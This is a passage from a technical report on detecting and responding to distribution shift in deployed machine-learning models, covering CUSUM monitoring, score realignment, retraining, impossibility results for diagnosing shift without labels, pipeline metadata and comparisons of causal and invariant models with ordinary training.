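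The test is slow to detect a failure that follows a period of good performance, because the score shrinks towards zero during that period. After 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy, it would typically take about 900 more at 80% for the score to reach 20. The usual remedy, called CUSUM, is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A false alarm is then certain to happen eventually, so the team instead controls how often false alarms happen. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 cases apart on average, and a fall to 80% accuracy takes about 140 cases to detect.

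CUSUM also works with other measures of error, and Darabi and colleagues used it with their withheld pilots. It met its target for false alarms in only 113 of 135 set-ups, mainly because some windows had much larger errors than the formula allowed for. Adjusting the threshold for such extremes and calibrating on twice as much data brought all 135 up to the target, though a higher threshold also delays detection. Sequential tests on outcomes can't start until the outcomes arrive, so a bank that learns of bad loans after nine months will detect a failure at least nine months late.

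### Falling back on something simpler

The fastest response to an alarm is to stop using the model, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. That works best if there is something to use instead. The wireless researchers ran a conventional statistical method alongside their neural network. In each window they compared the two on the same withheld pilots and used the better one in the next window. After one abrupt change, the network's error was more than four times the conventional method's, and the system switched within a window. Across four scenarios, the average error was roughly 40–60% lower than with the network alone.

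But their system had been minimising the wrong error. When conditions changed repeatedly, the base station failed to decode 33–39% of data blocks, compared with 16–17% if it had always used the conventional method. The network's errors were often smaller but of a kind that harmed decoding more. Monitoring that kind of error instead reduced the failures to 19–20%, which was still worse than never using the network in that scenario. This is a good reason to include "always use the conventional method" as a baseline when testing any such system.

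### Realigning the scores

If a change shifts a model's scores but leaves the cases in roughly the right order, the team can correct the scores and keep the model. This correction normally requires outcomes, but *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works without them. Some of these researchers worked for Kheiron, the company that made Mia.

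Their method matches percentiles by converting each score from the new machine to the old machine's score at the same percentile. Suppose 5% of images from the old machine score above 0.60, the recall threshold, and 5% of images from the new machine score above 0.75. The method then converts a new score of 0.75 to 0.60. A woman whose new image scores 0.70 would have been recalled without the correction, but her corrected score falls below the threshold.

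The researchers trained a model on British mammograms and set its threshold on images from a Hologic machine so that sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) equaled specificity (the share of healthy women cleared). They then applied it to images from three other makes. For an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, realignment raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.30 to 0.65. The same measure stayed at about 0.60 for Siemens machines and 0.64 for GE machines, where realignment mostly restored the balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

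About 250 cases from the new machine were enough. The team also simulated a software update by sharpening the images, and recalculated the correction every week from the previous two weeks' scores. The balance recovered quickly but not immediately, because the correction is based entirely on old images in the first week after an update and half on old images in the second.

Realignment depends on about the same share of patients having the disease before and after the change. It restores the old distribution of scores, whatever the reason the distribution changed. In spring 2020, it would have brought the share of patients with sepsis alerts back down to its old level, even if every extra alert had been for a patient who really was in danger.

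According to Roschewitz and colleagues, a team that knows the new share of patients with the disease can adjust the old scores to match it before realigning. If the cause of a shift is unclear, they advise against automatic correction and suggest waiting a few days so that people can look for other explanations. Realignment keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC. It also can't recover signs of cancer that a new machine fails to capture.

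The cause of a drop in performance is often unclear. *The silent trial* describes a model for obstructed kidneys in young children. Its performance dropped sharply when a hospital tried it on new patients without acting on the results. The new patients were younger, more of them had the obstruction on the right side, and their images looked different even after the same preparation. Adding age and side to the model improved its AUROC only slightly.

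### Retraining and rollback

If the relation between inputs and outcome really has changed, the team has to retrain the model and choose how far back the training data should go. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared models trained on all past data with models trained on only the latest four periods, usually years. They tested both on later data from several medical sources. The models trained on all past data were generally more reliable as they aged.

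One reason is that recently added inputs can disappear again. A US cancer registry introduced new codes for the extent of a tumour in 1988 and dropped them in 2003. Lung cancer survival models trained only on the latest four years of data came to depend on those codes, and their AUROC fell sharply when the codes were dropped. Models also trained on patients from before 1988 still worked without them. The exception was national COVID-19 data, where training on recent data worked better throughout. That dataset was very large, had few inputs and described a situation that changed from month to month. Old data can also slow a recovery, as it did after the Boston hospital switched to new item codes.

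Retraining is the wrong response to a fault that somebody will fix. In the wound example, the join that recorded contamination as zero raised the original model's error from 0.50 to 0.75. A model retrained on the faulty records would ignore contamination and lower the error to 0.67, but its error would stay there after the repair, while the original model's would return to 0.50. Retraining would reduce total error only if the fault lasted more than twice as long as the time from the repair to the next retraining.

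Faulty outcome data is worse. Suppose a failed job stops emergencies from reaching the health service's database. An audit would then count all the heat model's alerts as false, although the model was working correctly. If the team retrained the model on those records, it would learn that heat causes no emergencies. A team should therefore check that its inputs and outcome data are sound before retraining, particularly if the retraining is automatic.

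Updating a model without any outcome data is risky too. Darabi and colleagues let their network keep adjusting itself to recent pilots, and after 200 steps its error was between 1.2 and 5.4 times as high as before. To limit the damage, they compared each update with the current version on fresh pilots and accepted it only if it was clearly better. This test rejected 91 of 147 updates. A hospital could run the same test on recent patients whose outcomes it knows. The test would need to include patients with rare conditions, because Guan and colleagues warn that an updated model can lose what it had learned about those conditions.

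If a bad update gets through anyway, the team can roll back to the previous version, provided it has kept a copy. Rollback is quick and needs no new data, but it only works when the team controls what changed. Cloudflare could restore an old feature file because it produced the file itself. Restoring an older version of Mia would not have helped the Scottish researchers, because the images would still have come from the upgraded machines.

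## Can the source of a shift be identified from the data alone?

Retraining a model or realigning its scores can do harm if its operators misidentify the cause of a shift. Supporters of monitoring want to infer the cause from the data the model already receives. Supporters of change notices doubt that this is possible, and a small example is enough to justify their doubt.

### One shift with two explanations

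A music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers are about to leave. Its records list 80% of users as active and 20% as inactive. Within a month, 10% of the active users leave, compared with 60% of the inactive ones. The model flags every inactive user, so its precision is 60%. Later, the records list 60% of users as inactive, and nobody yet knows who will leave.

Many users may have lost interest. If active and inactive users still leave at the old rates, 60% of the flags will still be right. But the cause could instead be a failure in the join, the step that matches each user to a table of listening records and enters zero if it finds no match. If the join fails at random for half the users, half of the active users will look inactive, and the inactive users will look the same as before.

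| Out of 1,000 users | Before | After a change in behaviour | After a failed join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as inactive, so flagged | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Flagged users who leave | 120 | 360 | 160 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 26.7% |
| All users who leave | 200 | 400 | 200 |

Because the model receives the same inputs in both cases, the cases can't be told apart by drift tests, D3M, or any other method that uses only inputs and predictions. More data would not help, since the figure would still be 60% with a million users. A mixture of the two causes would also fit the data, with a precision anywhere between 26.7% and 60%.

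Outcomes would soon show whether the precision is 60% or 26.7%, since about 13 flagged users are enough to tell the two apart by the audit formula in the previous section. They would not identify the source of the shift, because a precision of 26.7% would also fit a change in behaviour in which most of the newly inactive users are on holiday and intend to come back.

Real records contain more than one input, and comparing inputs sometimes helps identify the source of a shift. If many of the "inactive" users still create playlists every day, a failed join becomes the more likely explanation. But this inference assumes that people who stop listening also stop making playlists. The assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowing the users and can't be checked in the new data alone.

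### What the impossibility results prove

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that an analyst can't calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on new data without an assumption that determines how the outcome relates to the inputs in that data. This holds even if the analyst knows everything about the old data, including the outcomes, and exactly how common each input is in the new data.

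One such assumption is covariate shift, which means that the relation has stayed the same. Another is label shift, which means that the outcome has become more or less common but people with a given outcome look the same as before, like the flu patients whose chance of a fever stayed at 80% in an epidemic. The paper proves that the same inputs can imply one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift, so any method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

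Assuming label shift gives an absurd answer for the streaming service. Before the shift, 60% of the users who left were inactive, as were 10% of those who stayed. With those rates, the inactive share can reach 60% only if every user is about to leave, which would make every flag correct. The same inputs are therefore compatible with a precision of 26.7%, 60% or 100%. Staff at the service would reject the 100% figure, but only because of their knowledge of the business.

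Estimates made without labels can still be accurate. The same paper proposes a way to estimate accuracy from a model's confidence, which worked well on many image datasets. On new photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, a standard image collection, the best version's estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for the main alternatives. But the paper acknowledges that this method, like all others, must fail on some kinds of shift. Its success on past shifts is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a new kind of upstream change.

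Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already proved a related result about training. They considered an algorithm that has labelled data from one source and must make predictions for another source, from which it gets only inputs. To make the task easier, they assumed covariate shift and one of two further conditions: that the inputs from both sources are similar, or that a single model of the chosen type would do well on both. With either condition alone, they could still construct, for any algorithm and any amount of data, a case in which the algorithm had at least an even chance of being wrong at least half the time.

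The proof uses two possible worlds with the same labelled data and the same new inputs, but opposite outcomes for every new case. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time in one world is right 20% of the time in the other, and nothing in its data indicates which world it is in. The two further assumptions together guarantee success, but checking that a single model does well on both sources requires outcomes from the new source.

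One of their examples concerns reweighting, a common remedy that gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. In a version with simple numbers, inputs range from 0 to 1, and the outcome in the old data is positive everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9. The model predicts positive below a single cut-off and negative above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, so the model is wrong only for inputs above 0.9.

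Then all the new inputs are above 0.9. Old cases in that range were positive, so reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and the model always predicts positive. If the old relation still holds, reweighting has taken the model from always wrong to always right. If outcomes in that range are now negative, it has done the reverse. The old data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which one applies.

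### Richer data and stronger assumptions

Images contain far more information than a single activity count, and this allows a partial answer. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method that classifies shifts in medical images without any new diagnoses. Once it has detected a shift, it takes three steps:

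1. Estimate from the model's scores how common the disease is in the new images.
2. Resample the old images so that the disease is equally common in them.
3. Compare old and new images again. If the difference has disappeared, only the frequency of the disease changed. If a difference remains, the images themselves changed, and a further comparison of the scores shows whether the frequency changed as well.

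In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, the method correctly identified 95% of the shifts in disease frequency and 85% of the mixed shifts with 1,000 images. With 500 X-ray or retinal images, or 250 mammography exams, it identified 89% of the shifts that came from a different mix of scanners or sources.

This is good evidence that data can sometimes distinguish one kind of shift from another. But the researchers created these shifts by resampling existing datasets, so the tests contained only the kinds of shift the method checks for. Roschewitz and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, such as a larger share of women, because both change the images.

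Other methods rely on different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the outcome and a few of the inputs have shifted, which makes the shift provably identifiable without labels or metadata. A failed join that empties a large table might well break that assumption. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) limits how the inputs for each outcome may change and requires every outcome to still occur in the new data. These assumptions can be reasonable, but an operator needs some reason outside the data to believe them.

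### Reweighting against optimal transport

Leest and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of assuming the wrong source of a shift. They compared two ways of estimating a model's current performance from old data with known outcomes.

Reweighting assumes that the population changed. For the streaming service in the example, it would triple the weight of each inactive user in the old data and halve the weight of each active one, giving a precision of 60%. Optimal transport assumes that the way users are recorded changed. It pairs new records with old ones to minimize the total difference between them, then gives each new user the outcome of the paired old user. Of the 600 users now recorded as inactive, it would pair 200 with old inactive users and 400 with old active ones, giving a precision of 26.7%. Each method would produce the same figure whether the population or the recording had changed.

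The researchers used data from KKBOX, a real streaming service, and a model based on decision trees. They simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling less active users, and a failed join by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. These are the average errors over 30 draws:

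| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true, and otherwise did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. When both things changed, assuming no change worked best, probably because the two effects partly cancelled out.

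### Reproducing a fault on old data

Recording how the data were produced makes it possible to identify the source of a shift. Suppose the streaming service stores a flag with each record showing whether the join succeeded. If the flags show that half of the joins failed, and 20% of the users with successful joins are inactive, as before, then behaviour hasn't changed. The service can then set activity to zero for a random half of its old users, run the model and calculate the precision of 26.7% without waiting for anyone to leave.

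Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, proved that if values go missing at random and such a flag marks each gap, a change in how many are missing is only covariate shift. In the example, users recorded as inactive leave at a rate of 60% if their join succeeded and 20% if it failed, however many joins fail. A model that uses the flag as an input can learn both rates. Without the flag, the relation between recorded activity and leaving changes whenever the failure rate does.

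Medical records often don't show which entries are missing. Zhou and colleagues worked with a healthcare provider whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while the true rate for adults in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would suddenly jump. It's impossible to tell from the records alone how many entries are missing, because a 50% vaccination rate with half the entries missing looks the same as a 25% rate with none missing.

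They also developed corrections for data without flags, which assume that the population is the same and that values go missing at random. These generally worked well in simulations that met the assumptions, but they made predictions worse on real records from two hospitals. When a model from one hospital predicted deaths at the other, its AUROC was 0.593 without correction and 0.540 or 0.555 with it. In the opposite direction, AUROC fell from 0.576 to 0.556 or 0.511. The researchers think the assumptions were probably false, since the hospitals' patients differed and doctors may skip a test because of a patient's condition.

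Leest and colleagues apply the idea of recorded metadata to six faults:

| Fault | Example | What reveals it | How to reproduce it on old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Users' ages disappear | A flag set before software fills the gap | Remove ages at the new rate and fill the gaps in the same way |
| Failed join | Age and country disappear together | A flag for each failed match | Remove the whole group of inputs at the new rate |
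| Stale snapshot | Listening totals stop updating | The age of the snapshot | Substitute older snapshots |
| Delayed events | The latest taxi trips are missing | The processing delay | Cut off recent events and recalculate the totals |
| Changed mapping | A payment code moves to another category | The original codes, stored with the categories | Apply the new mapping to the old codes |
| Workflow update | Some amounts arrive in another unit | The version number | Recalculate the inputs with the current mix of versions |

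The population may have changed at the same time, so the method also reweights the old data, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect. For example, if a payment mapping has changed, the method can still compare the old and new users' ages.

The researchers tested this on twelve public datasets from a benchmark called TableShift, in which the populations differ by region, source of hospital admission or a similar variable. They also used the KKBOX data, New York taxi trips and loans issued between 2007 and 2018. The population differences were real, but the researchers added the faults themselves. The next table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the faults were missing fields or failed joins:

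| Method | TableShift | KKBOX | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Reweighting on all inputs | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproducing only the fault | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproducing only the population change | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Reproducing both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both the population change and the fault worked best here and in most of the other comparisons. The exceptions include the loans with missing data, where assuming no change gave the best F1 score. Most of the improvement on the KKBOX data came from reproducing the population change, whereas almost all of it on the taxi trips came from reproducing the fault.

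The same approach can estimate how much a repair would help, by running the old data with and without the fault. A simulated 12-week case on the KKBOX data included five faults. In week 6, a failed join affected many users, but fixing it would hardly have improved the model, and correcting the payment mapping would have helped most. In week 12, refreshing the stale listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

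But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving almost doubled from the week before. The fall was in the data before the researchers added any faults, and they don't know its cause. Pipeline metadata can't show that users with the same recorded inputs have begun to behave differently.

### Evidence from outside the model

Pipeline metadata is one kind of context, the engineers' term for any information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and outcomes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that discuss or use context in monitoring, and divides context into information about the world that the data describe and information about the technical system that processes the data. This division is close to the distinction between population changes and recording changes.

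Their opening example is an online shop whose records show a sudden fall in page visits by younger users. The drift alert is the same for each of three explanations, but the outside evidence and the right response differ:

| Explanation | Where to look | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors | The campaign calendar | Wait |
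| A competitor's sale has changed younger users' behaviour | Market news | Retrain |
| A changed data format and out-of-date inputs have corrupted the data | Error logs and the age of the data | Repair the pipeline |

A calendar is weaker evidence than a join flag because it shows only that two things happened at about the same time, not what happened to a particular record. For example, the shop might run a campaign in the same week that its data pipeline breaks. Timing is more convincing when a change reaches different places on different dates, as the software upgrade did on the Scottish X-ray machines. Version numbers make this comparison easy during a gradual rollout, because the old and new versions process similar cases on the same day.

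The evidence is also useful only if the person who receives the alert can find it. The review cites reports that engineers often record the reasons for their monitoring rules only in Slack conversations or personal notes. The review can't show how often context leads to the right diagnosis, because it selected studies that discuss or use context and catalogued what they used.

### Where the metadata stop

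An organisation can add flags only to its own pipeline, but many upstream changes begin elsewhere, so the flags could mislead. Suppose another company compiles the streaming service's listening records, and a join fails in that company's software. The company sends a complete file that wrongly shows zero listening for half of the active users. The service's own join then succeeds for every user, so its flags show no failures, and the service concludes that the drop in listening is real.

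Partial metadata are still useful. In one experiment, Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once and varied how many were described in the metadata given to the method. With just one fault described, the method's estimates of current performance were already better than those from reweighting for every dataset and measure, and they improved with each additional fault described. However, the descriptions were always correct, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a wrong diagnosis, which is the danger when a supplier sends zeros that look genuine.

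Some metadata reaches the recipient along with the data. X-ray image headers include the software version, and a supplier could add a version number to every file. The recipient can also log when each file arrives and how many rows it has, which would reveal a late or incomplete delivery but not a column whose meaning has changed.

An independent measurement of the same thing can help show whether the world or the measurement changed. The health service in the heat example could compare its thermometers with a nearby weather station. In a cool summer both would show lower temperatures, whereas a recalibration would lower only the health service's readings. A reference input, such as the thermometer in the heated cabinet, provides the same kind of evidence. But a bank that buys a credit score usually can't measure the same thing independently or send the bureau a borrower with a known correct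 score. If the bureau changes its formula, the bank may have to rely on the bureau to report it.

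## Do causal and invariant models hold up better in tests?

Operators who can neither learn of a change nor trace its source need a model that keeps working despite it. Causal and invariant models are supposed to do this, but researchers have often compared them with ordinary models on real data, and the ordinary models have usually performed better. Most of these tests compared regions or groups of people, though, so they may be a poor guide to how a model would perform after a change in software or testing policy.

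### Sixteen tasks with and without the non-causal features

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether an American has diabetes, has a high income or voted in a presidential election. For each task, they trained models on some environments, which they call "domains", and tested them on another. To predict income, for example, they trained models on eight regions of the United States and tested them on New England.

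They sorted each task's inputs using published research, with a doctor's help for two hospital tasks. The diabetes task had 25 inputs:

| Category | Rule | Examples for diabetes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly influences the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking | 4 |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus any that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them | Weight, exercise, income | 17 |
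| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly influences it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, health insurance | 6 |
| Other | No clear causal link | State, survey year | 2 |

They then trained up to 23 kinds of model on each set of inputs, about 42,000 models in all, and chose the settings using only data from the training domains.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, the models that used only causal features often did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

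The causal models' accuracy also held up no better in the new domain than that of the models with all the inputs, even though causal models are arguably meant to be steady rather than accurate. In seven tasks, the causal models' accuracy fell significantly more. It fell less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because the causal model predicted that everybody would survive.

The causal sets were often tiny, with only 5 of 7,491 inputs for hospital deaths. The comparison therefore partly tests whether more information helps, which was not in dispute. The results from the five tasks with anti-causal features are more interesting. Alone, these features predicted about as well as a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. In the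 wound example, the number of blood tests was similarly helpful as long as the testing policy stayed the same.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set and, for 14 of the tasks, tried 500 random sets of inputs. Some of these sets clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Accuracy at new schools improved when the model ignored which skill the question tested. That skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, so this exception doesn't support the claim that causal models hold up better.

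Nastl and Hardt tried five methods that look for invariant relationships, including invariant risk minimisation and the penalty on unequal errors, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of the five did better on any of these tasks than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

Algorithms that try to discover causes from data did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of the six tasks where the researchers tried it. The PC algorithm, another standard method, did so in 4 of 14. It listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though that is more plausibly an effect.

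Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, and they don't think the results refute it. They also argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues re-examined this study and found that many of its "causal" features weren't stable, so they argue that it didn't really test the theory. They also found that in the three tasks where the models with all inputs had the largest lead (income, public health insurance and voting), many of the non-causal features had almost the same relation to the outcome in both domains. The ordinary models therefore had plenty of stable information that the causal models lacked.

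To show that the ranking can reverse, they simulated an outcome as

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for several non-causal features, and a and b are fixed. In training, s is 1. If s is still 1 in the test, the model with all the features wins. If s becomes −1, so that the non-causal relations flip, the model with only x wins.

As in the wound example, the ranking can change well before the relations flip. The model with only x performs better once s falls below 0.5 if there is one feature of each kind, a and b are both 1, and the features and the noise are independent, each with a variance of 1.

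However, this simulation calculates the outcome from r, so r behaves like a cause whose effect changes. The simulation shows that a model should avoid unstable features, which both sides accept. They disagree about whether non-causal features are more likely to be unstable in practice, which a simulation can't settle.

A developer also can't measure stability and keep the most stable features, because the measurements that Machlanski and colleagues used require outcomes from the new domain. A hospital doesn't have those outcomes on the day its software changes. Nastl and Hardt made these measurements only after running their experiments.

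### Hidden confounders and their proxies

In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues suggest why the extra features help. Suppose a state's economic policy affects both household incomes and who receives food stamps, but the dataset doesn't record the policy. The policy is then a hidden confounder. Keeping only the recorded causes won't make up for the missing policy data, but other inputs may act as proxies for it.

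Their main theorem applies when a hidden confounder differs between environments and the recorded inputs are either all causes of the outcome or all effects of it. In these cases, the information a model's predictions contain about the outcome equals the information its features contain about the outcome within each environment, minus whatever the final prediction fails to use. The researchers conclude that a model should learn how relationships differ between environments, as well as what they have in common.

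This equality doesn't always hold. A confounder could raise an input and lower the outcome by amounts that cancel out, so the outcome is equally common in every environment even though its relation to the input varies. The input would then be more informative about the outcome within each environment than in the pooled data, and the two sides of the equation would differ.

The case for proxies doesn't depend on the equality. Suppose that a heat model predicts a care home's emergency score Y from its indoor temperature X. The building's age U is unrecorded and, as before, older buildings are both hotter and farther from a hospital. P is the home's maintenance spending, which tends to be higher in older buildings:

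X = U + noise

Y = X + U + noise

P = U + noise.

All are measured from their averages, and U and each noise term have a variance of 1. The best prediction is 1.5X from temperature alone, and 1.33X + 0.33P from temperature and spending together. The table gives the mean squared errors when the model moves to a city where the average U is higher by 2, and when a new accounting rule adds 3 to every home's recorded spending:

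| Inputs | No change | City with older buildings | New accounting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Temperature and spending | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.33 |

Using spending as a proxy makes the model predict better in its own city and much better in the new one, but it also exposes the model to an accounting change that otherwise wouldn't affect it. A test that only moved the model between cities would correctly show that including spending helps across cities, but it wouldn't reveal the accounting risk.

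Reddy and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome rose with an input in every environment, but a hidden confounder made it appear to fall when the data were pooled. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and so did invariant risk minimisation, the penalty on unequal errors and a method that minimises the worst environment's error. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs restored the correct direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

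Their evidence that hidden confounders explain the real results is weaker. They estimated how much the relation between inputs and outcome shifted in eight tasks, and the estimate was about 2 for seven of them. That can't be right if the unit is bits, since a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information. They also asked GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders, which produces plausible candidates but doesn't show that they were responsible.

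### Invariance methods against ordinary training

Early papers on invariance methods often tested them on coloured digits, where a misleading relationship reverses by design. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, summarise what happened when other researchers tried more realistic data:

- DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared 15 methods on seven collections of images, including one that combines photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. No method consistently beat ordinary training. Most of the gains on coloured digits also disappeared when the researchers could not use the test environment to choose settings.
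- WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, contains seven datasets from real applications, such as satellite images and molecules. Neither invariant risk minimisation nor a method called CORAL, which makes features look alike across environments, improved on ordinary training on any of them. For detecting tumours in tissue slides, both were worse by more than ten percentage points.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) extended the comparison to 19 methods on tabular data, the format of most bank and hospital records. According to Nastl and Hardt, the pattern was similar.

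In 2025, Reddy and colleagues compared five methods on several TableShift tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's sets of inputs. These are the average accuracies in the new domains:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ordinary training of decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
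| Minimising the worst group's error | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Penalty on unequal errors | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The researchers averaged over random settings here instead of tuning each method. This probably hurts the two invariance methods most, because a badly chosen penalty can ruin a model, so the ordinary models' large lead over them is hard to interpret. The comparison between columns is more informative. Every method did worst with only the causal features, but three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features. A developer who drops inputs that have no plausible influence on the outcome may lose very little performance.

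### Causal knowledge as a guide

The most encouraging recent result comes from *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method that can use any input, not only likely causes. It automates feature engineering, which means combining raw inputs into more useful ones, such as dividing debt by income. It first estimates a causal diagram and sorts the inputs into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then learns by trial and error which inputs to combine and how, with a larger reward for improvements that use likely causes.

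CAFE had the best result on 14 of 15 public datasets, though sometimes by only 0.001. When the researchers deliberately shifted the inputs, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest methods without causal guidance. They also ran three tests with US census data, two using models trained on California data to make predictions for Texas and Ohio, and one using models trained on 2014 data to make predictions for 2018. CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of the three tests, a similar method without causal guidance did worse than using the raw inputs.

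The guidance seems to matter, since grouping the inputs by correlation instead lowered performance by 8% on one wine-quality dataset and 3% on a housing dataset. But the method assumes no hidden confounders, linear relationships and a causal diagram that never changes. The deliberate shifts also left all causal mechanisms intact, and theory predicts an advantage under that kind of change.

These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's study, which is evidence against discarding non-causal inputs. Malarkkan and colleagues use causal estimates to decide how to handle all the inputs, both causal and non-causal.

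Some researchers report success with models that use only causal variables. The model in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) was trained on younger patients and still predicted accurately for those aged 76 and over. That is useful for a hospital whose patients are getting older, but this test doesn't show whether the model would stay accurate after a change in how the hospital keeps its records.

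### What the tests contain

The same is true of most of the evidence above. Nastl and Hardt separated their domains in these ways:

| What separates the training and test domains | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Region of the United States | 3 |
| A personal characteristic, such as race, education or disability | 6 |
| Type of health insurance | 3 |
| School or type of college | 2 |
| How the patient came to the hospital | 1 |
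| How long the patient had been in intensive care | 1 |

None of these is a change in how data is recorded. In the survey tasks, people in both domains answered the same questions, so the tests could not reveal which inputs would fail if the questionnaire changed. Domains may also contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. Nastl and Hardt point out that the best possible prediction for each person is then the same in every domain, and it makes sense to use all the inputs.

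Image benchmarks have a similar gap. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, notes that the satellite images in WILDS test a model on later years but don't reverse the misleading relationships in the training data. Data split by date, as in *CAFE* and the critical-care study, could include an upstream change by chance. Unless somebody finds out when that change happened, its effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed over those years.

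Nastl and Hardt suggest two datasets that might favour causal methods. One is the Boston intensive care data, in which models' performance dropped much less under the new record system after experts had grouped the codes into clinical concepts. They say this could support causal modelling if those concepts reflect causal relationships. That seems too generous, because grouping the two codes for heart rate only adds the knowledge that they record the same thing, not any knowledge of what heart rate causes.

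The other dataset covers pneumonia patients at 78 US hospitals. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so a model could classify them as safe to treat at home. That prediction depends on the hospitals' policy. Using only causes of death as inputs wouldn't help, since asthma plausibly does affect a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The model would also have to represent the treatment. The data don't include a period after a policy change, so they can't show which model would have predicted best under the new policy.

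### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use an upstream change with a known date, in a place where the population in the data stayed roughly the same. Developers would train and tune every model on data from before that date. Outcomes would have to be recorded the same way throughout.

The test would also need several kinds of change because, as the wound example showed, a researcher could make either model perform better by choosing the right fault. The results should include the stable years before the change, when ignoring useful inputs hurts performance, and should measure recall at a fixed threshold as well as AUROC.

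Zhang and colleagues came fairly close to such a test in 2021. They trained models on intensive care records from three US regions to predict whether patients would die in hospital, then tested them on records from the South. At first, models trained in the other regions did as well in the South as a model trained there, so there was no loss of performance for the invariant methods to prevent. Strengthening the invariance penalties made predictions worse.

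The researchers then added an artificial input that agreed with the outcome for most patients in training but for only 10% in the South. A real equivalent might be a box that staff tick for patients they expect to die, until a new form tells them to tick it for those they expect to survive. The table compares ordinary training with the best of seven alternatives, most of which look for invariance in some form. The figures are AUROCs in the South, and the last two columns show what happened when the researchers chose settings using a separate group of hospitals, where the input was right only half the time:

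| Agreement in the three training regions | Ordinary | Best alternative | Ordinary, separate hospitals | Best alternative, separate hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 90% and 80% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 80%, 70% and 60% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 60%, 50% and 40% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

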